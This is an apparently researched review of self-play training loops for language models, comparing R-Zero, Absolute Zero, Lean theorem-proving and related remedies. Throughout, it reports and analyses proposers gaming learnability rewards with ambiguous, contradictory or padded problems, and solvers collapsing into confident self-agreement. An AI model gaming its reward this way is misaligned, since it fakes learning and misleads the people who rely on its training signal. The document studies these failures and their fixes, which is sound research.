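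Ill-posed problems have no single correct answer. They may be ambiguous, self-contradictory, or dependent on chance. A training loop's vulnerability to them depends on the method it uses to determine correct answers, so R-Zero and Absolute Zero are vulnerable in different ways.

### Two readings, ten answers

Suppose R-Zero's proposer generates the question "How many whole numbers lie between 10 and 20?" The answer is 9 if the range excludes 10 and 20, and 11 if it includes them. Suppose also that the solver never miscounts and that each of its ten answers is equally likely to follow either reading. The answers then split at random between 9 and 11, and the more common one becomes the majority-vote label.

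| Split of the ten answers | Probability | Proposer's reward | Passes the 3-to-7 filter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 24.6% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 6 and 4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 7 and 3 | 23.4% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 8 and 2 | 8.8% | 0.4 | No |
| 9 and 1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | No |
| 10 and 0 | 0.2% | 0 | No |

Weighting each reward by its probability gives an expected reward of about 0.75, before any penalty for repetition. The first three rows add up to an 89% chance of passing the filter. A sound problem that the solver gets right half the time, with wrong answers that are all different, has the same expected reward and the same chance of passing. R-Zero uses only the size of the largest group, which doesn't distinguish the two questions.

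If a question has three equally likely readings, the expected reward rises to 0.87 and the chance of passing rises to 99%, because the largest of the three groups usually contains four, five or six answers.

Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions because they would produce very low agreement. That is true when the answers scatter widely. If a solver's answers were spread evenly over 100 values, three of its ten answers would match only about 1% of the time, and the filter would reject nearly all such questions. But an ambiguous maths question usually has only two or three plausible answers, and the filter lets such questions through.

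The reading with the most votes becomes the label, although another ten attempts could easily have reversed the result. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, identify such near-ties as a weakness of R-Zero's filter, which measures the share of the most common answer but not that of the runner-up.

### A coin toss in Python

Absolute Zero's two-run check gives it better protection, although a program that returns one of two values at random still passes half the time.

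The ban on the `random` module doesn't rule out such programs. Here is one:

```python
def f(word):
    return hash(word) % 2
```

The built-in function `hash` turns the word into a large number, and the program returns 0 if that number is even and 1 if it is odd. By default, Python picks a new seed for hashing text each time it starts, so the same word can give 0 on one launch and 1 on the next. The two outputs agree half the time if the trainer starts Python afresh for each run, and always if both runs happen within one launch. Extra runs on fresh launches would make the check much more reliable, since all the outputs would agree only one time in 16 with five runs and one time in 512 with ten.

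When the program passes the check, the stored answer is 0 or 1, and a solver that guesses evenly is right half the time. Absolute Zero's formula then gives the proposer a reward of about 0.50, compared with −1 when the program fails. The average reward is therefore about −0.25, while a sound problem of the best difficulty gets 0.65. So Absolute Zero would let some random programs into its training data, but the reward would not encourage the proposer to write more of them, as long as the two runs are separate launches. R-Zero has no comparable penalty, and its proposer receives 0.75 for an ambiguous question.

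### The noisy television

Curiosity researchers ran into the same problem decades earlier. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The usual example is a television that shows random images. A learner rewarded for its prediction errors would watch it forever.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curiosity normally helped the agent reach a reward elsewhere in the maze. With the television there, the agent learned far more slowly, although some agents reached the reward consistently if the run was long enough.

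*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more experience can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no amount of data will remove. Ambiguous and noisy problems look learnable when the second kind is mistaken for the first. Neither a prediction error nor a solve rate of one half shows which kind produced it.

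Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress instead. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". A random television yields no learning progress, so the learner stops watching it. Oudeyer adds that an activity can be unlearnable because its causes are hidden from the learner. The hashing program is an example, because the seed fully determines its output but the solver never sees the seed.

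A proposer is in a worse position than an agent that happens to find a television showing random noise, because it can generate any number of random problems. R-Zero's reward encourages this, since an ambiguous question keeps earning reward as long as the solver's answers to it disagree.

Whether a proposer that followed learning progress would avoid the trap depends on how the trainer measures progress. In Absolute Zero, a solver faced with new coin-toss programs would stay at 50% however long it trained, so its progress would be zero. In R-Zero, the randomness comes from the solver's own choice between readings, and training can remove it. If most questions like the one about 10 and 20 end up with labels that leave out the endpoints, the solver learns that convention, and agreement rises from 50% towards 100%. A trainer that measured progress by agreement would record a large improvement,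 though the solver would have become no better at counting. Learning progress reliably protects against noise only if something other than the solver's votes decides what is correct.

### Seven experiments on what gets into the training data

*Survive or Collapse*, from researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Cisco, reports the most systematic test of how bad problems affect a proposer-solver loop. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and solver, trained it for up to 700 steps, and varied three parts of the system.

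- **The data gate.** With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format got in, including programs that crashed.
- **The solver's reward.** A *grounded* solver earned 1 for matching the Python interpreter's output. An *ungrounded* solver earned the share of its 16 answers that agreed, so an answer that 12 of the 16 attempts gave was worth 0.75, right or wrong.
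- **The proposer's reward.** This was 1 minus the solver's accuracy. A grounded proposer's reward measured accuracy against the interpreter's output, and an ungrounded one's measured it against the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

They ran seven of the eight combinations on a Python task in which the solver predicts what a program prints. They then repeated all seven in a small language they had invented, with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, `MAX(x, NEG(y))` gives 5 when x is 3 and y is −5. Every expression that runs has exactly one integer answer, and the model could not have seen the language before.

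| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the invented language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

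The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language. On Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, while every run without it ended below 0.01. Two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code, showed the same pattern. Each score on the invented language comes from 150 test expressions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The second and third rows are the most surprising. A solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached 0.67, almost as high as one rewarded for correct answers. Agreement can evidently work well enough as a reward when every problem has one definite answer. This is encouraging for R-Zero's labelling method, but R-Zero has no gate that could guarantee its problems have one definite answer.

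#### How the ungated runs failed

An ungrounded solver can fail even when the problems are unambiguous. The easiest way to earn the agreement reward is to give the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, the reward does nothing to change the answer, even if it is wrong. In both ungated Python runs with an ungrounded solver, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers almost always agreed and were almost never right.

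Accuracy also fell in the invented language, to 0.38 and 0.18. That language has no ambiguous outputs, so the training method must partly cause this self-agreement trap.

The ungated runs with a grounded solver need a different explanation, because agreement earned those solvers nothing. The researchers blame programs whose output depends on one of three things:

- **Hash order.** `list({"red", "green", "blue"})` can put the colors in a different order each time Python starts.
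- **The display of decimals.** Python shows 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that sensibly answers 0.3 is wrong.
- **Side effects.** A program that adds a line to a file and returns the number of lines gives a new answer on every run.

(The decimal example differs from the other two. Python prints the same digits every time, so running the program twice would not expose it.)

In the invented language, grounded solvers without a gate stayed close to their starting accuracy. The researchers conclude that ambiguous Python programs caused the other collapse. Their comparison supports this, but the ungated Python pool also contained programs that failed to run, while programs in the invented language can fail in few ways, chiefly division by zero. The paper gives no count of ambiguous or broken programs, so either kind could have caused most of the drop in accuracy. An uninformative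 reward should leave accuracy near 0.14, so the fall to almost zero suggests that the model learned some harmful behavior, which the researchers do not identify.

#### When a better-informed proposer does more harm

With an ungrounded solver and no gate, a grounded proposer sped up the collapse on Python. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since a proposer whose reward uses the correct answers might be expected to slow the collapse. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to settle on a single answer, and the solver's reward does not depend on whether that answer is correct.

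The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the gate. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there. In the invented language, the run with the grounded proposer finished well ahead, at 0.38 against 0.18. With the gate on, a grounded proposer and an ungrounded solver worked well together.

#### Letting the gate leak

The researchers also tested a leaky gate, which had a fixed probability of admitting a proposal that failed the check. They tried seven values of this probability, the leak rate, from 0 to 1. Both the proposer and the solver were ungrounded.

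At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. The problem was therefore visible in the training data at a much lower leak rate than in the test score.

Anyone who watched only a broader average over several tests would have thought the loop was healthy after it had lost the skill it was practising. At a 40% leak rate, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It dropped below the starting value only at a 70% leak rate.

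In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of failures through. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.48, compared with 0.69. This is surprising, because the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. A late leak may be worse, or individual runs may vary a lot. Either way, the leak carried a risk and brought no benefit.

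The solver also stopped improving under a strict gate, once it had used up the old problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool.

#### Not a test of a learnability reward

The proposer in these experiments earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, with no exception for problems the solver never gets right, so an impossible problem earned the highest possible reward, 1. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that such a reward encourages the proposer to write invalid problems, because the solver's accuracy on them is zero.

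This limits what the collapse shows about proposers like those in Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Some of the ungated proposals may have been hopeless problems that a learnability reward would have discouraged. But a coin-toss problem earns about 0.5 under either formula if nothing filters it out. The experiments give good evidence that a loop of this kind needs a gate, but they do not measure how strongly a learnability reward encourages a proposer to set noisy problems.

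### R-Zero's labels and its late decline

R-Zero uses a learnability reward, and its labels became less accurate as training went on. Huang and colleagues took 200 filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and compared their labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The labels matched on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that estimated label accuracy also fell in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

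The solver's performance eventually fell as well. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds at three model sizes and used Gemini, Google's model, to judge the labels. Each score in the table is an average over seven maths tests, with label accuracy in brackets.

| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 (71%) | 27.2 (53%) | 25.1 (51%) | 25.2 (44%) |
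| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 (69%) | 39.2 (55%) | 37.0 (52%) | 38.3 (45%) |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 (71%) | 48.4 (56%) | 49.1 (49%) | 46.5 (42%) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models start to decline later. The smallest model's score peaked in round one and the largest's in round three, which is consistent with that conclusion, but this is only three models, and the middle one scored almost the same in its first two rounds. All three still scored well above their starting points after round four.

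Bad labels alone do not explain when the decline begins. Label accuracy was almost the same at every model size, but the smallest model began to decline after a round with 71% accurate labels, while the largest performed best with 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce a model's variety or exaggerate its biases.

R-Zero's gains disappear with longer training. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. Huang is also R-Zero's lead author. The average score rose from 46.2 for the untrained model to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

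### Ambiguous, or only harder?

A solver's majority vote will be wrong more often on harder questions, even if they are clear, so a fall in label accuracy does not by itself show that the questions have become ambiguous.

Huang and colleagues favor difficulty as the explanation. They gave the solver from the end of round one questions from all three rounds, and its accuracy against GPT-4o's answers fell from 59% to 53% to 47%. A fixed model would do worse on later questions if they got harder, but also if more of them had two readings, because it would only sometimes choose the same reading as GPT-4o. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 48% to 52.5% and then fell to 44%, which does not suggest a steady rise in difficulty.

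Treating one model's answers as the truth makes the distinction even harder to see. GPT-4o would answer the question about 10 and 20 with either 9 or 11, and the comparison would count the label as right only if it matched. Gemini's estimates were lower than GPT-4o's by 8 points in round one and 14 in round three. The gap may have grown because the questions became more ambiguous, because they became too hard for one of the judges, or only because the two samples differed.

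Wei, Ding and colleagues have better evidence that difficulty and solver error account for part of the fall. They ran a loop much like R-Zero's on an 8-billion-parameter model, and people checked and corrected the reference answers. Label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. When other solvers voted on the same fifth-round questions, one that had trained on questions aimed at its past mistakes, with near-ties removed, produced correct labels 75% of the time. Because the questions were identical, the ten-point difference came from how the solvers had trained, not from ambiguity in the questions.

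The strongest evidence that ill-posed questions also become more common comes from Li and colleagues. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, attempt 200 questions from each round of R-Zero and judge whether each was clear, consistent and solvable, with an answer that could be marked. The share that qualified fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Rising difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall, because a very hard question can still pass unless it is too hard for the judge to assess.

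R-Zero's filter lowered the share of valid questions. Only 27.6% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid. The shares before and after filtering imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Li and colleagues kept questions with agreement between 30% and 80%, a slightly wider range than the original. A question with two equally likely readings passes that filter 98% of the time.

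Ambiguity in the strict sense was not the commonest fault. Li and colleagues sorted 1,317 invalid questions from the solver's training sets:

| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
| --- | --- |
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguous | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed, or another fault | 6.0% |

A contradictory question can split the vote just as an ambiguous one does. Suppose the proposer asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. But R-Zero prompts the solver to put a final answer in a box, so one attempt might treat 3 and 4 as the legs of a right triangle and answer 6, while another might answer 0. If those two answers are about equally common, the proposer gets as much reward as it would for a good problem.

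Li and colleagues also tested whether such questions harm the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions, which shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, while in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers did about equally well at first, but the one trained on repaired questions finished at 49.9 on the seven maths tests and the other at 46.5, barely above the untrained model. GPT-5.6-Sol might also have improved the questions in other ways, so the 3.4-point difference may not be entirely due to validity. It is still the most direct evidence that ill-posed questions hold a solver back.

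They do not account for the whole collapse. Between rounds five and ten, the share of valid questions in R-Zero recovered from 39.5% to 49%, but the solver kept getting worse, and by round ten its majority vote was right on only 2% of the *valid* questions. This looks like the self-agreement trap from the Python experiments, where the solvers also ended up almost always wrong, but Li and colleagues do not report whether R-Zero's solver had come to agree with itself.

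The questions had also become repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the solver's training questions in round one and 69% by round five. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compares wording, and it split the largest type into 22 groups. Other proposers have drifted in ways that don't involve ambiguity. Some have written needlessly complex problems for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and a learnability reward tested alongside a system called SOAR narrowed the range of topics.

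## Attempts to keep self-made problems sound and useful

Much of R-Zero's trouble came from having no way to tell sound questions from broken ones. Using the proof checker Lean avoids ambiguous questions and mistaken majority votes, because each problem is a statement in a formal language and each answer is a proof that Lean accepts or rejects. But proposers working in Lean have also drifted, towards problems that are sound but almost useless as practice.

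### True theorems that teach nothing

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford tried to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as they could. Their proposer and solver both started as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each round, the proposer wrote a simpler, related practice theorem for each one the solver had not yet proved. The solver made eight attempts at each theorem, real or invented, and Lean checked the proofs.

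One version of the system rewarded the proposer based on the solve rate alone. After about four million generations (complete model outputs), its theorems had deteriorated. Over 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the real theorems, and the conclusions had grown to nearly ten times the usual length.

Here is a made-up theorem of that sort. For every real number x, at least one of these holds:

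x² + 1 > 0, or x³ = 7x − 2, or x⁵ < x + 40.

The theorem is true because x² + 1 is always positive, and the other two parts are padding. A solver that tries to prove the first part finishes in one line, while one that tries another part gets stuck. The solve rate can therefore fall between 0 and 1, which earns the proposer a reward even though the solver has practised little beyond looking for the easy part.

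Bailey and colleagues show two practice theorems that proposers wrote for the same unsolved theorem about side lengths. By round 195, the proposer trained with the remedy described below had written a version that assumed an order for the lengths, a case the full proof needs. The proposer trained on solve rates alone had written a convoluted set of alternatives.

Lean does not reject a problem for being convoluted, or even for having contradictory conditions. A theorem about an impossible triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8 is valid in Lean whatever its conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

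Dong and Ma's (2025) *STP*, an earlier Lean system, trained its proposer on statements that the solver could only just prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat the drift towards artificial complexity as a known problem and seek a mathematical remedy. They represent theorems as points in a network. If the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially, under certain assumptions about what a trained solver can do. To keep the proposer away from convoluted theorems, they define a measure of how varied its theorems are and an algorithm that increases this variety step by step.

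### Rewarding relevance and clarity

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which is another copy of the starting model. It gives each practice theorem three marks:

- **Relevance**, from 0 to 5, for how much the theorem would help with the unsolved one. A copy of the unsolved theorem gets 0, even with the variables renamed.
- **Complexity**, from 0 to 4, for how convoluted the conclusion is.
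- **Redundancy**, 1 if the theorem has assumptions it does not need and 0 otherwise.

The Guide's score is then

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. A complexity mark of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0, however relevant the theorem is.

The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a solve-rate term. The term is 1 minus the solve rate, except that it is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose a practice theorem gets 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. Its score is 7 and its solve-rate term is 0.75, so the reward is 5.25 before the trainer rescales rewards within each batch. The padded theorem about x would probably get a complexity mark of 3 or 4 and receive no reward.

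The main experiment ran for over 230 rounds, far more than R-Zero's three. It produced over 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than the 51.3 billion that *STP* generated in Lean. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as short and simple as the real ones.

The solver also kept improving. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far and estimated that it would level off at 67.1%, 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. In eight million generations, the guided system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning did not prove in four million.

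The small model overtook the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 after 200 rounds, or 6.3 million generations, but the comparison favored the small model. The large model had four attempts at each theorem. The small one had used about 1,900 generations per theorem and was training on those same theorems, and its score counted every theorem it had ever proved. The result is evidence that long practice can make up for size on a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

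#### How much the Guide mattered

Removing the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, a smaller drop than the quality of the theorems would suggest. The estimate varies by about 1.1 points depending on which data are used in the fit, but the guided system was ahead at every stage of training, so the small difference of 1.6 points is probably real.

In another version, the proposer had no Guide and did not see the unsolved theorems. It could write any theorem, and the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, and only a little from the Guide's quality scores.

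Both of these stripped-down proposers wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty. The one that lacked only the Guide eventually supplied far more provable practice theorems than the guided one, which would have counted as success under a learnability reward, but the solver proved fewer of the real theorems.

Some evidence suggests that the guided theorems helped the solver prove real ones. For the last 300 real theorems it proved, the solver had trained on more and more of the related practice theorems in the run-up to the proof. This could be because the practice led to the proof, or because the solver was getting better at that kind of mathematics anyway.

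#### How far the cure comes from inside

The Guide depends on outside input, even though one model supplies all three roles. Bailey and colleagues wrote its marking scheme by hand after a long test run, in which they read the proposer's theorems and noted what was wrong with them. They then told the Guide to mark down theorems with those faults. The base model also followed the required format only 54.7% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and then froze it. They expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

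The loop can also fail because of how the solver is trained. With one common training method, the solver soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a theorem. Nearly every theorem then had a solve rate of 0 or 1, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

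### Stronger checks on the answers

Other groups have brought in more from outside, most directly a better verifier. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a proposer write specifications for Rust programs. A specification defines which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the output. The solver writes the program and a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Unit tests, such as those in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, cover only a few inputs.

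The check was worth a great deal. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs instead of only the verified ones, single-attempt accuracy fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on one benchmark and from 25.3% to 11.3% on another. (Their headline figure, a 9.6-fold improvement, comes from training on a benchmark's own specifications and comparing the result with a baseline that ended up worse than a system with no training at all.)

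Verus cannot check whether a specification is worth meeting, though. In one of the paper's examples, a function must return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the specification requires that no element exceed the result and that the result appear in the list. If a proposer omitted the second condition, a program that always returned 2,147,483,647, the largest number the type can hold, would pass. Wilf and colleagues filter the specifications, but their filter runs Verus without checking the function body, so it can catch malformed specifications but not pointless ones.

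Their proposer is under less pressure to drift than the one in Lean, because it isn't trained with a reward. It is given 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's results, and asked to write a new one at a given level. This controls difficulty only loosely, since the solver met specifications intended to be easy 55% of the time and those intended to be hard 36% of the time.

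### Source documents

Few subjects have a formal checker like Lean or Verus. For those that don't, *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As solver, it sees only the question. The answer therefore comes from an existing text instead of a majority vote, as in R-Zero, and the proposer has information that the solver lacks.

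The paper shows two questions generated from the same passage about the solar system. At step 50, the proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it generated a question about another planet whose moon exactly covers its star in an eclipse. This question gives the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver has to find the distance to the star. A solver can work that out by proportion without reading the passage.

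The model's average score on a set of maths and general tests was 35.8% before training, 40.7% after training without documents, and 43.9% after training with them. The loop without documents therefore produced more than half of the gain achieved with them.

A question can be unfair even when the text contains its correct answer. The proposer might ask something that makes sense only to a reader of the passage, and the validity check covers little more than format. Many of the questions are also multiple choice with four options, so an unanswerable question can still earn a reward through the solver's guesses. The proposer's reward is highest when half of eight attempts are right, and it falls gradually on either side. If the solver can only guess among the four options, the formula gives an average reward of about 0.68 out of 1, three-quarters of the 0.91 it gives for a sound question that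 the solver gets right half the time.

### A few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller changes to R-Zero. Its system, R-Few, shows the proposer zero to five human-written questions each time, drawn from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 (1% or 5% of a large public dataset). The solver trains on both the human-written and the invented questions.

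The clearest example of drift slowing down comes from comparing R-Few with a rerun of R-Zero. In the rerun, a measure of the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions dropped from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered only because the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. R-Few's questions became harder while keeping roughly the same length and variety.

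With the larger pool, the 8-billion-parameter model finished an average of 3.0 points ahead of R-Zero over all nine tests. (Yu and colleagues describe this as the gain in maths, but the maths scores in their table differ by 3.4.) Some of the lead may come from the solver's own practice on human questions, which would help even if the proposer's questions were no better.

### Training the proposer first

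Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, attribute the instability to the loop itself. The proposer is trained to match the solver's ability, which keeps changing, and they use a simple model to show how the proposer can end up moving in the wrong direction.

On a single scale of difficulty and ability, the solver might be at 10 and the proposer's questions at 11. The questions are slightly too hard, so training pushes the proposer towards easier ones. If the solver then improves to 12, questions at 11 are already too easy, and the last update has made them easier still. This happens whenever the solver improves by more than the gap that the proposer was correcting.

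When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the difficulty of the questions did swing back and forth. Every version of the solver found the fourth proposer's questions easier than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. The proposer's moving target could explain this, but so could a change in the number of broken questions.

DARC trains the proposer and the solver one after the other instead of in a loop. It first trains the proposer against a fixed solver to write questions about a given document at a given difficulty, with target solve rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. The proposer is then frozen, and the real solver trains on its questions from easy to hard. The labels come from a majority vote over answers from a copy of the solver, but this copy can read the document.

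DARC raised scores by an average of 10.9 points across three base models and nine tests. The table compares it with the other methods, using figures Fan and colleagues report for two Qwen3 models.

| Method | What it adds to the loop | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Nothing | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| *SPICE* | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
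| R-Few, smaller pool | Human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| *DARC* | Documents and a proposer trained in advance | 52.2 | 56.3 |

The SPICE figures come from a rerun. The scores Liu and colleagues published average 51.4 and 55.4 on the same tests, which would leave DARC less than a point ahead. R-Zero, which uses no outside material, achieves most of the best method's gain over the untrained model at the smaller model size, and more than half of it at the larger.

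It is also unclear how much of DARC's lead comes from separating the two stages of training. Fan and colleagues tested versions without the document-based labels, the trained proposer or the difficulty levels, but not one in which the proposer kept adapting to the solver. The documents helped less with labelling than one might expect. On questions where reading the document changed the 4-billion-parameter model's score, the model did better with the document only 50.9% of the time, and only 39.2% of the time when the document was long. Even so, replacing the document-based labels with ordinary majority-vote labels lowered the trained solver's maths score by 1.7 points.

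### Asking several solvers

Selvendran and Zhang's disagreement reward was meant to address solvers that are confidently wrong, but it may make ambiguity worse. Their three solvers are the Llama model and two copies of a Qwen model that sample with different amounts of randomness. The disagreement score is 0 if the solvers' most common answers all match, 0.58 if only two match and 1 if all differ. The proposer receives half of this score on top of the usual reward for uncertainty.

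The question "How many whole numbers lie between 10 and 20?" can be answered with 9 or 11, depending on whether the endpoints count. If each of the three solvers is equally likely to give either answer, they will disagree three times out of four, for an average disagreement score of about 0.43. A clear question on which they all agree scores 0. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal an ambiguous question just as well as a habit shared within one model family.

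The method gained 1.3 points on competition maths but lost 0.6 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school problems. Selvendran and Zhang ran it for only one round, so they could not tell whether it prevents R-Zero's decline in later rounds.

### Which problems get in, or how the proposer is paid

Researchers disagree about which part of the training loop to fix. *Survive or Collapse* argues for the data gate. In its experiments, a strict gate kept the loop stable under every reward tested, and no reward kept it stable without one. The paper argues that adjusting the reward without gating the data "addresses a downstream symptom rather than the binding constraint".

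The Lean experiments look like a counterexample. No test of validity is stricter than a proof checker, and the proposer earned rewards only for theorems with checked proofs. The theorems still degenerated, and changing the reward stopped this.

The two findings are compatible because different things collapsed. In the ungated Python runs, the solver collapsed to below 1% accuracy. In Lean without the Guide, the theorems collapsed, but the solver still did much better than one trained without practice theorems. A soundness gate stops the solver from learning falsehoods, but it doesn't make the problems useful to learn from. A 2026 position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, makes a similar point about plateaus, noting that a loop can produce more data without producing more that the solver can learn from.

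A gate could also try to catch useless problems, for example by discarding any theorem with three "or"s in its conclusion before the solver trains on it. In the Stanford system, the Guide's marks affected only the proposer's reward, and the solver trained on practice theorems regardless of their marks. An experiment could instead use the marks only to filter theorems, without letting them affect the reward. This would probably be very wasteful, because the proposer would keep earning rewards for padded theorems and the filter would have to discard most of them.

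The distinction starts to disappear when the proposer also loses its reward for a rejected problem. Absolute Zero does this by giving a reward of −1 for programs that fail the checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* goes further by multiplying three factors, for a valid problem, correct code and suitable structure, so an invalid problem gets no reward however well structured it is. Replacing this product with an all-or-nothing reward made the results worse.

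What a check can measure matters more than where it is placed. A program can decide whether a proof is valid or whether code gives the same output twice, but usefulness depends on a purpose, and in these systems people have supplied that purpose.

### What the remedies do to the claim of self-set goals

In the Stanford system, the goal is to prove 3,323 theorems that the researchers chose. The proposer invents practice theorems only as steps towards that goal, like a pupil who makes up her own exercises for a set exam. It therefore has less freedom than Absolute Zero's proposer.

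When the proposer wrote problems freely, the solver did not get better at proving the listed theorems, but this is weak evidence against self-directed learning. A learner following its own interests has no reason to improve on a list it has never seen, and the experiment did not measure what else the solver might have learned. *CompassPlay* describes the opposite risk, that a proposer may exploit target problems it can see, which is one reason the Guide scores copies zero for relevance.

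The Guide also assesses whether a problem is worth solving apart from its difficulty, which earlier proposers did not do. The case for calling the system autotelic would be stronger if the model had learned to make this judgment through its own experience, but the Guide uses a marking scheme that people wrote.

| Remedy | What comes from outside | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Guide | Target theorems and a marking scheme | Weaker: the proposer chooses steps, not ends |
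| Verus | A fixed verifier, starting problems and difficulty levels | The verifier changes nothing; assigned levels weaken it |
| Documents | Passages drawn at random | Slightly weaker: the draw picks the topic |
| Human examples | Up to five questions per prompt | Little change |
| Training the proposer first | Documents and three difficulty levels | Much weaker: goals no longer follow the learner |
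| Several solvers | A model from another family | Weaker: other models' answers affect the reward |

Verus plays the same role as the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, or gravity for a child building with blocks. Documents and human examples also do little to weaken the claim that the learner sets its own problems, but for a different reason. Colas and colleagues argue that people take most of their goals from their culture, and a question prompted by something the learner has read is still the learner's question. Liu and colleagues describe their system as able to "continuously generate its own increasingly challenging goals and achieve them". That is a fair description of the questions, although the model doesn't choose what it reads.

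DARC's proposer stops learning before the real solver starts, and people decide in advance how hard the questions will be and in what order they come, so nothing the solver learns can change what it practises next. DARC therefore least resembles a child choosing what to build, although it has the best scores in the comparison above.

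## Whether the reward tracks what the solver learns

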